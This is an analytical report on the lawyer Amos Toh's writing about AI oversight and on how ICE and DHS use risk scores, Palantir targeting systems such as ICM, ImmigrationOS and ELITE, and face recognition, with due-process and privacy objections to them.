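# Amos Toh on AI in immigration enforcement and DHS surveillance

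## Who is Amos Toh, and what has he said about AI in immigration enforcement?

Amos Toh is a lawyer who writes about how governments use artificial intelligence (AI). He is senior counsel and manager in the Liberty and National Security Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and one of its agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), rely heavily on the kind of data analysis he studies. The Brennan Center has published a good deal about DHS, but Toh has written little of it. He has discussed DHS in two longer texts, each time as one example among several. In a 2024 interview, he raised a concern about law enforcement agencies, which would include ICE, though he did not name it.

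### Career

Toh studied law at the National University of Singapore and New York University, according to his Brennan Center biography. He was previously a fellow in the Brennan Center program he now helps manage, according to an older biography at Just Security, an online journal of national security law. He also co-wrote a report on a movement, led by anti-Muslim hate groups, against foreign law in the United States, and attended the pretrial proceedings in the 9/11 case at Guantanamo Bay as an observer.

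From 2015 to 2019, Toh was legal adviser to the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an independent expert who reports to the UN on threats to free speech. He was then senior researcher on AI and human rights at Human Rights Watch. There he investigated poverty and inequality, focusing on governments that made public services worse through their use of AI and companies that used it to exploit workers.

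Immigration does not appear in any of these biographies. Lawfare and Tech Policy Press both list him as a contributor and use the same words to describe his current focus, which is how "the business of military AI is reshaping the conduct of war".

### What DHS and ICE do, and why they need data

The main immigration agencies are part of DHS. Customs and Border Protection polices the borders and ports of entry. US Citizenship and Immigration Services decides applications, including those of refugees. ICE works inside the country, where it arrests, detains and deports people.

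That division explains much of why ICE seeks so much data. Border officers meet travelers in person, but ICE usually has to find people first, and the address in an immigration file may be years out of date. ICE also supervises people it has not detained and has to decide how closely to watch each of them. The University of Michigan (2026) describes an agency that contracts with private companies and draws on other government bodies for people's locations and real-time movements, biometrics (such as face images) and online behavior. Speed is part of the appeal. According to 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*, a senior ICE official told a border security conference that the systems of Palantir, a data analytics company, had in effect given officials such a list, and that ICE could now find houses to raid and people to arrest more quickly.

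Toh's Brennan Center colleagues wrote in Just Security's *DHS Must Evaluate and Overhaul its Flawed Automated Systems* that DHS is probably the largest collector and consumer of detailed personal information in the US government. The department searches travel records, social media and visa applications for patterns it thinks deserve a closer look. The links between its systems have since drawn criticism too. Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026) reports that witnesses described a growing network of interconnected databases at a July 2026 hearing held by two members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and Hank Johnson.

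### What Toh has said

Toh's 2024 comments respond to a memo that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued that March on how federal agencies may use AI. Before deploying a system that could affect people's rights or safety, agencies, including DHS, had to assess its likely impact, weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, and consider whether a method without AI would work better. After deployment, they had to keep monitoring the risks, train their staff and notify the public.

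In Federal News Network's *Is the AI leash on federal agencies too long*, an interview with the journalist Eric White, Toh called the memo one of the most robust frameworks of its kind but described two ways an agency could avoid its safeguards. First, the agency's chief AI officer could waive them after finding that compliance would reduce safety or impede critical operations. Second, the safeguards applied only where the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision, and the same officer decided whether it was. Toh does not give this example, but suppose an immigration officer reads a risk score next to a case file and orders closer supervision. If the agency holds that the file was the main basis for the decision, the score needs no impact assessment.

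Toh thought both tests were highly subjective. He singled out law enforcement, where he expected agencies to "waive minimum practices in the name of critical law enforcement imperatives", and he said that past failures to follow safeguards had done significant harm to civil rights. ICE is a law enforcement agency, so his warning applies to it, although he did not mention ICE, DHS or immigration anywhere in the Federal News Network conversation. He did not object to every exception. He suggested that an agency in a hurry could do a short impact assessment first and a fuller one later, as long as it did not skip the assessment.

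Just Security's *The Nuts and Bolts of Enforcing AI Guardrails*, also from 2024, does mention DHS by name. It is about whether agencies can police their own AI, with DHS as the main cautionary example. The evidence that Toh wrote it is good but indirect. His author page at the journal lists an article with the same lead picture, the White House behind red flowers. The text uses "we", so he presumably had a co-author.

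Part of the case concerns funding for oversight. DHS had asked for $9.9 million to open and run the office of its chief AI officer, less than 0.01 percent of its $107 billion total request. The department's existing watchdogs had asked for more ($18 million for the Privacy Office and $48 million for the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties), but Brennan Center research had already found that they had too few staff to check the department's operations.

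The other part is those watchdogs' record. The civil rights office had not published an impact assessment of the department's operational activities in more than a decade. One of its few published assessments had approved searches of electronic devices at the border without reasonable suspicion of wrongdoing. The Privacy Office was struggling to enforce privacy training and to oversee the department's purchases of personal information from data brokers. Toh and his co-author blamed these failures on weak investigative powers, little support from leadership and poor access to operational decisions. They feared that a chief AI officer would face the same pressures, and they wanted Congress to put the safeguards into law.

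This criticism concerns the department's institutions and does not examine any ICE tool. Most of its evidence comes from earlier Brennan Center research. The criticism dates from the Biden administration, before the present enforcement campaign. There is no known testimony, regulatory comment or press quotation by Toh about ICE. There is also no known statement by him on the Hurricane Score (ICE's estimate, from 1 to 5, of how likely a person under its supervision is to abscond) or on ImmigrationOS and ELITE, the Palantir products that ICE uses to select and locate people.

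### What belongs to his colleagues

Most of the Brennan Center's direct criticism of AI at DHS comes from people other than Toh. When the budget office released its memo, Faiza Patel, the senior director of Toh's program, gave the center's public reaction in a press release (Brennan Center, 2024). Two months later, Just Security's *As DHS Implements New AI Technologies, It Must Overcome Old Shortcomings* urged the department not to add AI to screening and social media monitoring programs that had never proved their worth. Reason's *Be Wary of the Department of Homeland Security's AI Ambitions* attributes that article to Patel and Spencer Reynolds. Their reading of the DHS budget also makes the $9.9 million figure look less reliable, because one section of the proposal sought $5 million to staff the chief AI officer, while another listed $9.9 million for two full-time employees.

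*DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025), from the think tank New America, cites the Brennan Center for the criticism that the budget office's guidance looks at a tool's effect on the individual, "downplaying the systemic context in which these tools are used". The quotation comes from *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, which Just Security published in early 2025. It should not be attributed to Toh, because New America credits the center and no individual, and his author page does not list the article.

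The Just Security article does, however, bear on whether Toh was right in 2024. It goes through the inventory of AI systems that DHS had published the month before. DHS had at first presumed that every use of AI in immigration affected people's rights. It then applied the "principal basis" test and withdrew that label in many cases, leaving 39 systems across the department that it counted as affecting rights or safety. A border system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles did not get the label because an agent reviews the output before acting on it. Toh had objected to this kind of discretion. The article gives less support to his expectation about waivers. It reports five requests for one-year extensions, which are different from waivers, and calls that a small number.

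Toh may also have written an April 2024 opinion piece in The Hill, which the Brennan Center republished, but without a byline his authorship is uncertain. The piece criticizes the same two loopholes in the memo, calls the department's privacy and civil rights watchdogs chronically understaffed, and uses the same comparison as the "nuts and bolts" article, a New York City hiring-software law that employers could largely exempt themselves from. A colleague in the same office might have made the same points that month.

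### From military AI to DHS

Toh's most substantial recent work is *The Business of Military AI* (2026), a Brennan Center report he wrote with Emile Ayoub on the companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. Toh and Ayoub went through defense procurement data and found that two firms, Palantir and Anduril, had grown faster than nearly all comparable contractors. In fiscal year 2025, Palantir took in $903 million in defense revenue, and Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance towers, took in $912 million. Both also sell to DHS, and the report covers those sales on a single page.

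Toh and Ayoub write that some of the capabilities Palantir sells to the military "have spread to federal and local law enforcement". Their example is the Investigative Case Management system, which Palantir built for DHS. It combines immigration records, employment data, location information and hundreds of other data points, and generates reports on potential targets for detention and deportation. Their account of the system is one sentence long, and is the closest Toh is known to have come to describing a tool for choosing whom to deport.

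Anduril's technology, by Toh and Ayoub's account, moved in the opposite direction, from the border to the military. One of the company's first government projects, in 2018, was a "virtual wall" for DHS on the Mexican border, made up of towers whose cameras use computer vision to detect and track people. Software called Lattice connects the towers and alerts agents in real time. Anduril has put up more than 300 of them along the southern border, at a cost of around $861 million. It then took what it had learned there to the Pentagon, and its military drones now use Lattice to identify and track targets for strikes. The report therefore describes technology moving both ways between the military and domestic enforcement.

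Some of Toh and Ayoub's objections apply to DHS more readily than others. Much of their report concerns how the Pentagon overpays, through exemptions from a 1962 law that makes contractors certify their costs and through special contracts that avoid ordinary procurement rules. Applying that argument to DHS would require separate evidence about its contracts. The worry that people defer to software applies more easily. Toh and Ayoub fear that commanders who should verify an AI-generated target will simply accept it, and an immigration officer with a list of addresses could plausibly do the same. They make this point about soldiers, but the unsigned Just Security article applies it to ICE in a passage on tools that extract information from phones and email.

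The connection is firmer on purchased data, because Toh has raised the same complaint about both departments. The 2024 article faulted the DHS Privacy Office over purchases from data brokers. The 2026 report objects to similar purchases by the military, which may include information about Americans that should require a warrant. One of its two examples, a tool for aggregating and analyzing social media, belongs to the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS. An unsigned companion piece, the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), backs a bill that would stop government agencies from buying certain kinds of sensitive data without legal process.

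The waiver clause is the strongest link. The budget office's memo covered ordinary federal systems, while the White House was drafting a separate memorandum for national security systems, which Toh expected in his 2024 article to be weaker. President Biden issued it later that year. Toh and Ayoub write that it also lets agencies waive safeguards that create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and that officials can renew the waivers every year without limit. Agencies need not tell the public, or even Congress, which high-impact systems they run. Toh and Ayoub are writing about the Pentagon, but the memorandum also governs AI at the DHS Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which belongs to the intelligence community and has a largely domestic focus, so their criticism applies directly to one part of DHS. ICE is outside the intelligence community, and Toh's 2024 argument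 about the budget office's memo is still the relevant one for its ordinary enforcement systems.

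## How do the scoring and targeting tools work, and what does Palantir supply?

Most public information about ICE's scoring and targeting tools comes from contract papers, court testimony, leaked documents and the AI inventory that DHS published in late January 2026. Law enforcement was the most common use listed in the inventory, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the minimal transparency standards the Trump administration set.

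### From records to an arrest

The tools differ, but they mostly follow the same steps. Software combines records that government agencies and data brokers hold separately and links them to particular people, so an address from one agency appears beside an immigration file from another. Some tools then score or rank the people or their addresses. An officer sees the result and decides what to do. By then, a mistake in the linking can be hard to spot because the officer is looking at a finished profile.

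Testimony in an Oregon lawsuit gives an unusually detailed account of how officers use these tools in the field. The suit challenges arrests without a warrant, and its lead plaintiff is a woman whom ICE detained in Woodburn on October 30, 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that officers testified to using ELITE, a Palantir app that one of them called "kind of like Google Maps". The app plots people with an "immigration nexus", which can mean little more than some past contact with the immigration authorities and which naturalized citizens can also have.

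In Woodburn, agents went to an apartment complex because of "intelligence" from ICE's Portland field office. It is unclear whether that intelligence came from ELITE. One officer called the complex "target rich" in a group chat, meaning that several vehicles there had owners with a criminal or immigration nexus. Agents passed license plate numbers at random to a colleague, who ran them through a database. When a man got into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list, the team followed it without confirming who was driving. During the arrests, an officer photographed the lead plaintiff and ran the photo through Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app. The app returned a "similar person", but the officer was not sure it was her, and a second search returned someone else.

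People decided which complex to watch, which plates to check, whom to follow and whom to arrest. The software supplied dots on a map, an owner's name and two possible faces. The officers were also under pressure to act on this information. One agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed in showing that ICE's warrantless arrests in Oregon were unlawful.

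### The Hurricane Score

ICE applied the Hurricane Score to people it had already found and decided not to detain. They were in the Intensive Supervision Appearance Program, which lets some immigrants live at home while their cases are pending and monitors them with GPS trackers or a phone app that checks their face and location. The program had about 182,500 participants in November 2024.

ICE built the model itself and started using it in February 2019. According to DHS's *Hurricane Score* entry in the inventory, it is a "quasi-binomial, binary classification" model trained on closed cases. "Binary" means that each past participant either absconded or did not. Training finds how strongly each known fact about those participants went together with absconding. A standard model of this kind then estimates the probability *p* that a current participant will abscond as

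$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

where each *x* is a fact about the person and each *b* is a weight learned from the old cases. ICE's version reports a score from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest risk. DHS gives neither the weights nor the cut-offs between the five scores in its entry, so an outsider cannot calculate what moves a person from a 3 to a 4.

In an October 2024 letter, the department's chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, listed some of the inputs: the number of violations, the length of time in the program and whether the person has a travel document (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024, *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants*, Associated Press). The inventory also lists sex and age.

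Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, points to another input, the level of monitoring the person was already under. This creates a feedback loop in which closer supervision raises the score, and the higher score can justify closer supervision. The loop could be worse than Mackler describes, because people under closer watch may also have more recorded violations, which were also an input. But nobody has published figures on how often this happened.

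At periodic case reviews, an analyst or officer entered the person's details, got the score and could weigh it with other factors in deciding whether to change the level of case management or the tracking technology. DHS concedes that a wrong score might lead to requirements that are too strict or too lenient, and it lists no way for the person to appeal. Hysen wrote that the score "does not make decisions on detention, deportation, or surveillance". Paromita Shah, who runs the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law, told the Associated Press that people scored as flight risks are more likely to stay in detention. The inventory entry supports a narrower claim, that the score could affect how closely ICE supervised people who were already out of detention.

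ICE no longer uses the score. DHS marked it as retired in its July 2026 inventory update, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed, reasonably, that the score had not helped ICE as intended.

### The Risk Classification Assessment

ICE uses this older tool just after an arrest, when it decides whether to hold someone. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first researchers to obtain the algorithm and publish how it works. They date its use to 2012. The tool uses the person's criminal history, family ties and other data, according to The Verge's report on a New York lawsuit over it. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of the tool's use in the New York City area, reports that as first designed it could lead to detention, release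 on bond or release under community supervision. The officer and a supervisor make the decision and can depart from the tool's recommendation.

The tool's recommendations changed in June 2017 because ICE changed its detention policy, not because the people it arrested had become more dangerous. Until then, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. *Risk Assessment as Policy* recounts that on June 5 ICE removed release as an option and made the tool refer cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. The tool then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Someone it would have recommended for release on June 4 could no longer get that recommendation a day later, even with the same record.

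Officers seldom overrode the tool in favor of release. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, it recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or about 3 percent, according to DHS inspector general figures reported by HSToday. The inspector general was concerned that even these releases were poorly explained, since 190 of the 266 sampled had no sufficient justification on file. The low release rate does not prove that officers deferred to the software, because they may have agreed with it or followed the same policy that had shaped it. Officers also often did not use the tool. ICE had done no assessment for 33 percent of the people it detained, and nine of its 25 field offices had completed less than three-quarters of their required assessments, according to *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, HSToday's summary of the June 2024 findings.

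It is unclear whether ICE still uses the assessment. There is no known announcement of its retirement or confirmation of its use in 2026. The inspector general's report *ICE’s Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used* recommended a formal policy on when officers must run the tool and how they must explain departures from it. That recommendation is marked closed. The report also recommended that ICE put an office in charge of the process, which is still listed as open.

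The tool may matter less now because ICE issued new guidance on its detention authority in July 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*). If the law requires detention, a risk recommendation can't affect whether someone is detained. Villagran (2026), in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, reported in September that hundreds of federal judges have ruled against the policy and that the Supreme Court may have the final say.

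### Investigative Case Management

As far as is known, neither risk score is a Palantir product. Palantir mainly supplies tools for joining records and finding people. The company says it is a "data processor" whose customers use its tools on their own data, according to Documented's *Immigrant Advocates Are Targeting Tech*. That description of the technology is fair, but it leaves out most of what the joined data makes possible.

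The oldest of Palantir's three main ICE systems is Investigative Case Management (ICM). Palantir won the $41 million contract in 2014, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump's Ravenous Appetite for Deportations* (2025). ICE (2019) explained in a contract justification that ICM is a version of Palantir's commercial software, Gotham, configured for Homeland Security Investigations, the ICE branch that investigates crimes.

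Agents use ICM to track a case from start to finish, and they can also search it to build one. Feng and Stanley (2026), in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), report that a search can return a person's schooling, family relationships, phone records, biometric traits, and home and work addresses. It can also return the immigration and employment records that Toh and Ayoub mention. The data comes from sources including the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the database that tracks foreign students, and agents can add files extracted from seized phones. ICM also holds data on US citizens, because Homeland Security Investigations can investigate them for crimes.

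To look for alternatives to Palantir, ICE asked companies for information in July 2024 and received over fifty responses, according to the notice reproduced by SAM Daily (2025), a digest of federal contract announcements. After follow-up sessions with some of the companies, ICE said in June 2025 that it expected to buy from Palantir without competition, which is called a "sole source" purchase. It did so mostly because it thought no other company could build the system soon enough. ICE wanted a replacement system running by 2026. Palantir promised one within ten months, against an estimated 18 to 24 for its competitors, as Biometric Update's *ICE Advances Sole Source Deal With Palantir For New Surveillance Backbone* reported.

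### ImmigrationOS

In April 2025, ICE ordered ImmigrationOS, an addition to ICM, by changing its existing support contract. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project dates the order to April 17, values it at $30 million, and summarizes three functions from the contract justification. The first is to help select and apprehend the people ICE prioritizes for removal, such as violent criminals, gang members and those who have overstayed a visa. The second is to track people who leave on their own, with "near real-time visibility". The third is to organize the logistics of deportation, from identifying a person to removing them.

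The $30 million covered only the first five and a half months of a two-year project, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*. ICE wanted a prototype before September 25, 2025. *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* (ExecutiveGov, 2025) reported that ICE awarded Palantir a further contract for licenses and maintenance on that day, and that ICE's deportation branch was already using the system. Feng and Stanley put the whole ICM deal, including ImmigrationOS, at over $145 million by March 2026.

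To avoid competition, ICE cited an "urgent and compelling" need and argued that Palantir had "deep institutional knowledge of ICE operations" after more than a decade of work for the agency. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) object in *From Records to Raids* that if Palantir is the only practical supplier because ICE already depends on it, each purchase helps to justify the next. They accept that ICE could defend the award on grounds of urgency and compatibility with its existing systems. I think the ICM search strengthens their objection, because ICE had heard from dozens of other companies less than a year before.

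How ImmigrationOS ranks people is not public. The contract documents list the groups ICE wants to prioritize, but not the rules or weights that put one person ahead of another.

### ELITE

Two accounts of ELITE describe quite different products. In its inventory, DHS lists it as *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* and describes a tool that extracts addresses from rap sheets and warrants, which are often hard to read. Commercial language models pull out the addresses and put them into a standard form. Officers then review the leads and decide which to act on. ICE has used the tool since June 2025.

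The other account comes from a leaked user guide. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, published in January 2026, describes a map that ICE fills with potential deportation targets. Selecting a person brings up a dossier, with a "confidence score" for their current address. Later that month, the outlet released a version of the guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. According to Feng and Stanley, the dossier includes the person's name, photo, date of birth and the number immigration agencies assign to them. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, US Citizenship and Immigration Services and a source called CLEAR, probably the Thomson Reuters data broker product. IBTimes UK reported that the score runs from 0 to 100. A high score means that the person probably lives at the address, not that they are dangerous or deportable.

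Both accounts could be accurate, because an AI inventory has to cover only AI, and the map and dossiers may run on ordinary software. Feng and Stanley still think the entry greatly understates what the product does, and the Oregon testimony supports their account of how officers use it. According to the same testimony, ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". The inventory entry is also relevant to whether ELITE counts as high-impact AI.

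It is also unclear which contract pays for ELITE. IBTimes UK says it is funded by a $29.9 million contract that began in September 2025. But an award notice for $29,898,236 names ImmigrationOS, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS)*. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues consider the relationship between the two products unresolved. Just Futures Law has sued ICE for records that might settle it, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

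### What the 20 million figure counts

Matthew Elliston, an assistant director at ICE, gave the 20 million figure at the Border Security Expo in Phoenix in May 2026. It referred to people ICE could potentially detain, according to Harici's *Palantir systems give ICE agents access to 20 million-person target list*, which summarizes the 404 Media report. The system could direct agents to one person's home and then show whether other potential targets lived nearby. That sounds like ELITE, though the accounts of the speech do not tie the number to a particular product.

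The figure is therefore not a count of people ICE has decided to arrest. It is also well above the Associated Press's 2024 estimate of 11 million people living in the country illegally. If both numbers are roughly right, the list probably includes many people who are in the country lawfully, or many duplicate and outdated entries. The first explanation is plausible because "immigration nexus" has a broad meaning.

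The number comes from four people who attended the conference, two of them from an organization that campaigns on corporate accountability, and no document confirms it. 404 Media itself advised some skepticism about what the officials said. The same is true of Elliston's other claims. He said that Palantir's technology draws on 30 to 40 datasets and has raised ICE's success in locating targets from about 27 percent to just under 80 percent. He also said that it has cut hours of investigation to 10 or 15 minutes, as Latin Post's *ICE Agents Now Have Access to Data on 20 Million People* (2026) reported. The 80 percent figure is hard to compare with the Oregon officer's poor opinion of the leads without knowing what ICE counts as locating someone.

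### Face recognition and social media

ICE and Customs and Border Protection officers use Mobile Fortify at the last stage, when they are already facing someone. It compares the person's face or fingerprints with agency records to help identify them, according to FedScoop's description of the inventory entry. Elliston said that officers had used it 200,000 times, with a false match rate of 0 percent. That rate is difficult to believe after Woodburn, where two searches for one woman pointed to two different people, unless ICE leaves "similar person" results out of the count. The Oregon court noted that only fingerprinting could provide certainty.

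According to No Tech for ICE's *ICE’s Top 10 Surveillance Technologies* (2026), however, ICE officials have said that a match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the app contradicts it. No Tech for ICE is a campaign group, so its account should be checked against the original statements. If the account is right, the officer is hardly reviewing the software's answer.

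Social media monitoring is meant to help ICE find leads. In October 2025 WIRED reported that the agency wanted nearly 30 contractors to search platforms around the clock for information to support raids and arrests. At that point ICE was only asking companies what they could offer. By August 2026, according to Mackler, it was moving ahead with the plan and had bought access to an AI platform that can analyze more than 8 billion posts a day. Thirty contractors can read only a tiny fraction of that, so software has to filter the posts before a person sees them, and the filtering method is not public.

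Palantir also supplies a product for handling leads from the public. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* entry describes a language model that summarizes tips submitted online so that analysts can get to the urgent ones sooner. ICE also pays 13 companies to trace people's whereabouts through data brokers and AI-assisted research. Mackler writes that each company may receive up to 50,000 cases a month, which would allow up to 650,000 in total.

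## What are the due-process and civil-liberties objections, and how are they answered?

### Toh's objections

Toh's clearest argument about fair procedure concerns national security systems. Toh and Ayoub object that the 2024 memorandum on those systems does not tell agencies how to remedy AI's harms to people's rights. They write that those affected therefore lack "a meaningful opportunity to challenge or seek redress for such harms". Within DHS, this objection applies to the Office of Intelligence and Analysis.

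They also argue that using AI models to collect and analyze Americans' personal data on a large scale is "a significant invasion of privacy at odds with the Fourth Amendment", which limits government searches and seizures. On speech, they warn that software used to read social media could infer a person's associations and location, and may miss sarcasm or parody.

These arguments are about the military and intelligence agencies. Others have made the case against ICE, and the strength of their evidence varies a good deal.

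### A score the person never sees

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away any person's liberty without due process, and "any person" includes noncitizens inside the country. To decide how much process someone is owed, courts usually apply a three-part test from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh:

- the interest that the person stands to lose
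- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how much extra safeguards would probably help
- the government's interest, including what the extra safeguards would cost

The Supreme Court ruled against George Eldridge, whose disability benefits had stopped before he got a hearing, and held that a hearing afterward was enough. But one of its reasons was that recipients could see the information the agency relied on and respond to it before their payments ended.

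Amy Belsher, a lawyer at the New York Civil Liberties Union, told The Intercept in 2020 that ICE did not show people how its Risk Classification Assessment tool had rated their flight risk or danger. They got a basic form stating that ICE had decided to detain them. At that stage, they had no access to a lawyer, could not submit evidence, and could not appeal within the agency.

On the first part of the test, the person's interest is freedom from jail, which is about as strong as such interests get. On the second, only the person would notice some mistakes, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else or a missing family tie. Showing people their rating and the facts behind it would catch some of these. On the third, the government wants to get people to their hearings and protect the public, and it has to process many arrests quickly. Printing the rating costs almost nothing, though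 handling corrections would take officers' time. The test therefore strongly supports disclosure but gives less support to a full hearing before every detention.

The government's best reply is that a later hearing can fix the mistake, the argument that prevailed against Eldridge. The government can also cite *Demore v. Kim* (2003), in which the Supreme Court upheld detention without a bond hearing for certain noncitizens with criminal convictions while their deportation cases were pending. But the first reply only works if there is a later hearing, and ICE's July 2025 guidance denies bond hearings to many of the people it detains. Hundreds of judges have ruled against that policy, in effect preserving the hearings that the government's due-process defense depends on.

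The Hurricane Score is harder for critics to challenge because it affected how closely ICE supervised people who were already free. An unnecessary GPS tracker is a loss of liberty, but a smaller one than jail. DHS could also argue that the score itself deprived no one of liberty, since an officer made the decision.

Mackler argues that the score's use of demographic information raises serious equal protection concerns. According to Just Security, Hysen's team at DHS found that ICE was not testing the score enough for bias, ran more tests, and concluded that it showed no demographic bias. This partly answers the objection by providing useful evidence about groups, although the evidence comes from the department itself. It does not address the risk to an individual whose file contains a mistake, and DHS acknowledged that the model could give high scores to people who were unlikely to abscond.

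ICE has retired that score, but a similar problem remains at US Citizenship and Immigration Services. Its Asylum Text Analytics tool flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny. Mackler reports that applicants do not learn that the tool has flagged them, and that officers need special authorization to raise its findings in an interview. Two honest applicants who used the same translator might submit statements that share some phrases, and either could quickly explain why if an officer asked. DHS could reasonably answer that explaining its methods would show people committing fraud what to avoid. That is a reason to keep the matching method secret, but the officer could still show the applicant the passage that looks copied.

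### The 2020 lawsuit

In 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defender organization, sued over the Risk Classification Assessment in *Velesaca v. Decker* (cited in Frankel 2025, *A Role for Artificial Intelligence*). They alleged that ICE's New York office had adopted a "no-release policy" and that the algorithm served as cover for it. They argued that this violated due process and immigration law, which calls for an individual decision about each person.

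Their evidence came from ICE's own records, which the New York Civil Liberties Union had obtained through an earlier lawsuit. The Intercept reports that ICE removed bond from the tool's options in 2015 and release in 2017. From 2013 to 2017, the tool recommended detention without bond for 53 percent of the people it rated "low risk". From June 2017 to September 2019, it did so for 97 percent.

The 53 percent figure averages years before and after the bond option disappeared, so it probably hides an earlier rise under the Obama administration. The jump to 97 percent is still very hard to explain by a change in who was arrested. The plaintiffs argued that releases should, if anything, have gone up, because ICE was arresting more people without criminal convictions.

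DHS generally defends its tools by saying that officers make the decisions, but officers in New York departed from the algorithm's recommendation less than 1 percent of the time after 2017. As with the national figures, the cause could be deference to the software or the detention policy behind the software. The lawsuit's theory is closer to the policy explanation.

Immigration judges, by contrast, released about 40 percent of the people ICE had detained, according to the complaint. This figure is the closest thing to an outside check on the tool, but it is not an error rate, because judges hear evidence that ICE did not have and can set a bond where the tool could no longer suggest one. It does show that judges, once asked, were willing to release many people who had waited weeks or months in jail.

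ICE declined to comment on the suit to The Intercept. In May 2020, Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction against the no-release policy, finding that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed. The order targeted the practice of detaining nearly everyone and did not outlaw risk scoring. An agency could presumably satisfy it with an algorithm that could recommend release and officers willing to consider release.

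### How often are the tools wrong?

Small error rates matter when a system covers millions of people. As an illustration, suppose that 1 percent of the 20 million records ICE is said to have on its phones carried a wrong address:

$$20{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 200{,}000$$

That would be 200,000 wrong addresses. ICE would raid fewer wrong homes than that, because it visits only a fraction of the addresses and officers may spot some of the mistakes first. The 1 percent figure is hypothetical.

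The real rates are mostly unknown. Hendrix (2026) reports in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* that more than 80 percent of the risk-management fields in DHS's January 2026 inventory were empty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that ICE and Palantir had declined to say whether ImmigrationOS has any safeguards against mistaken identity.

The best available evidence on wrong addresses comes from ICE. If the agency locates its targets just under 80 percent of the time, as Elliston said, then about one attempt in five fails. Some of those attempts presumably failed because the person was out or had just moved, but 1 percent still looks like a low guess for the share of wrong addresses.

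The same figures also support ICE's case for efficiency. The success rate used to be about 27 percent, so each attempt is now much less likely to send officers to the wrong place. Critics tend to compare the software with perfection, when the alternative was an old address in a paper file. But faster searches also allow more attempts. At the old rate, 100 attempts would produce 73 failures, while 400 attempts at the new rate would produce about 80. The tool can be more accurate and still send agents to just as many strangers' homes.

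The harm from an error depends on what happens next. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, defending immigration stops in a Supreme Court opinion, wrote that if someone is a citizen or lawfully present, "that individual will be free to go after the brief encounter". Laperruque, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, replies that face recognition undermines this assurance because "erratic AI software" may now determine whether ICE holds a person. Kavanaugh's argument depends on agents believing a person's documents, and if officers may ignore a birth certificate when the app contradicts it, the encounter might not be brief. Burke and Tau (2026), in *Department of Homeland Security intensifies surveillance in immigration raids, sweeping in citizens*, describe federal agents in Minneapolis boxing in a man's SUV in the middle of the street as he drove to work.

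The *Mathews* test is little help when agents go to a wrong address, because the person who opens the door may not be the target and may have no case in which to object. The Fourth Amendment fits better because it requires agents to have good enough grounds for a stop or search. An address with a low confidence score is weak grounds, but a court would need to see the score to know that.

### The Medicaid data case

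The best-documented privacy dispute concerns Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. A group of states sued to stop the federal government from giving enrollees' data to immigration authorities. In December 2025, Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that ICE could receive basic details, such as addresses, about people who were in the country unlawfully. It could not receive their medical information, or data on citizens and lawful permanent residents.

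That ruling helps the government's case. A judge who looked closely at the question allowed some use of health program data for deportation, though many critics regard any such use as an abuse.

ICE then obtained data that the order did not allow it to have and passed it to Palantir, as WNYC's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* reports. The sharing paused in May 2026, and Palantir said the data had been purged. The states' attorneys general, all Democrats, still objected. They told the court that each new violation made it harder to trust the government with the data and to reassure patients and clinics about privacy. They also pointed to "ICE's inability to identify Medicaid records in its possession".

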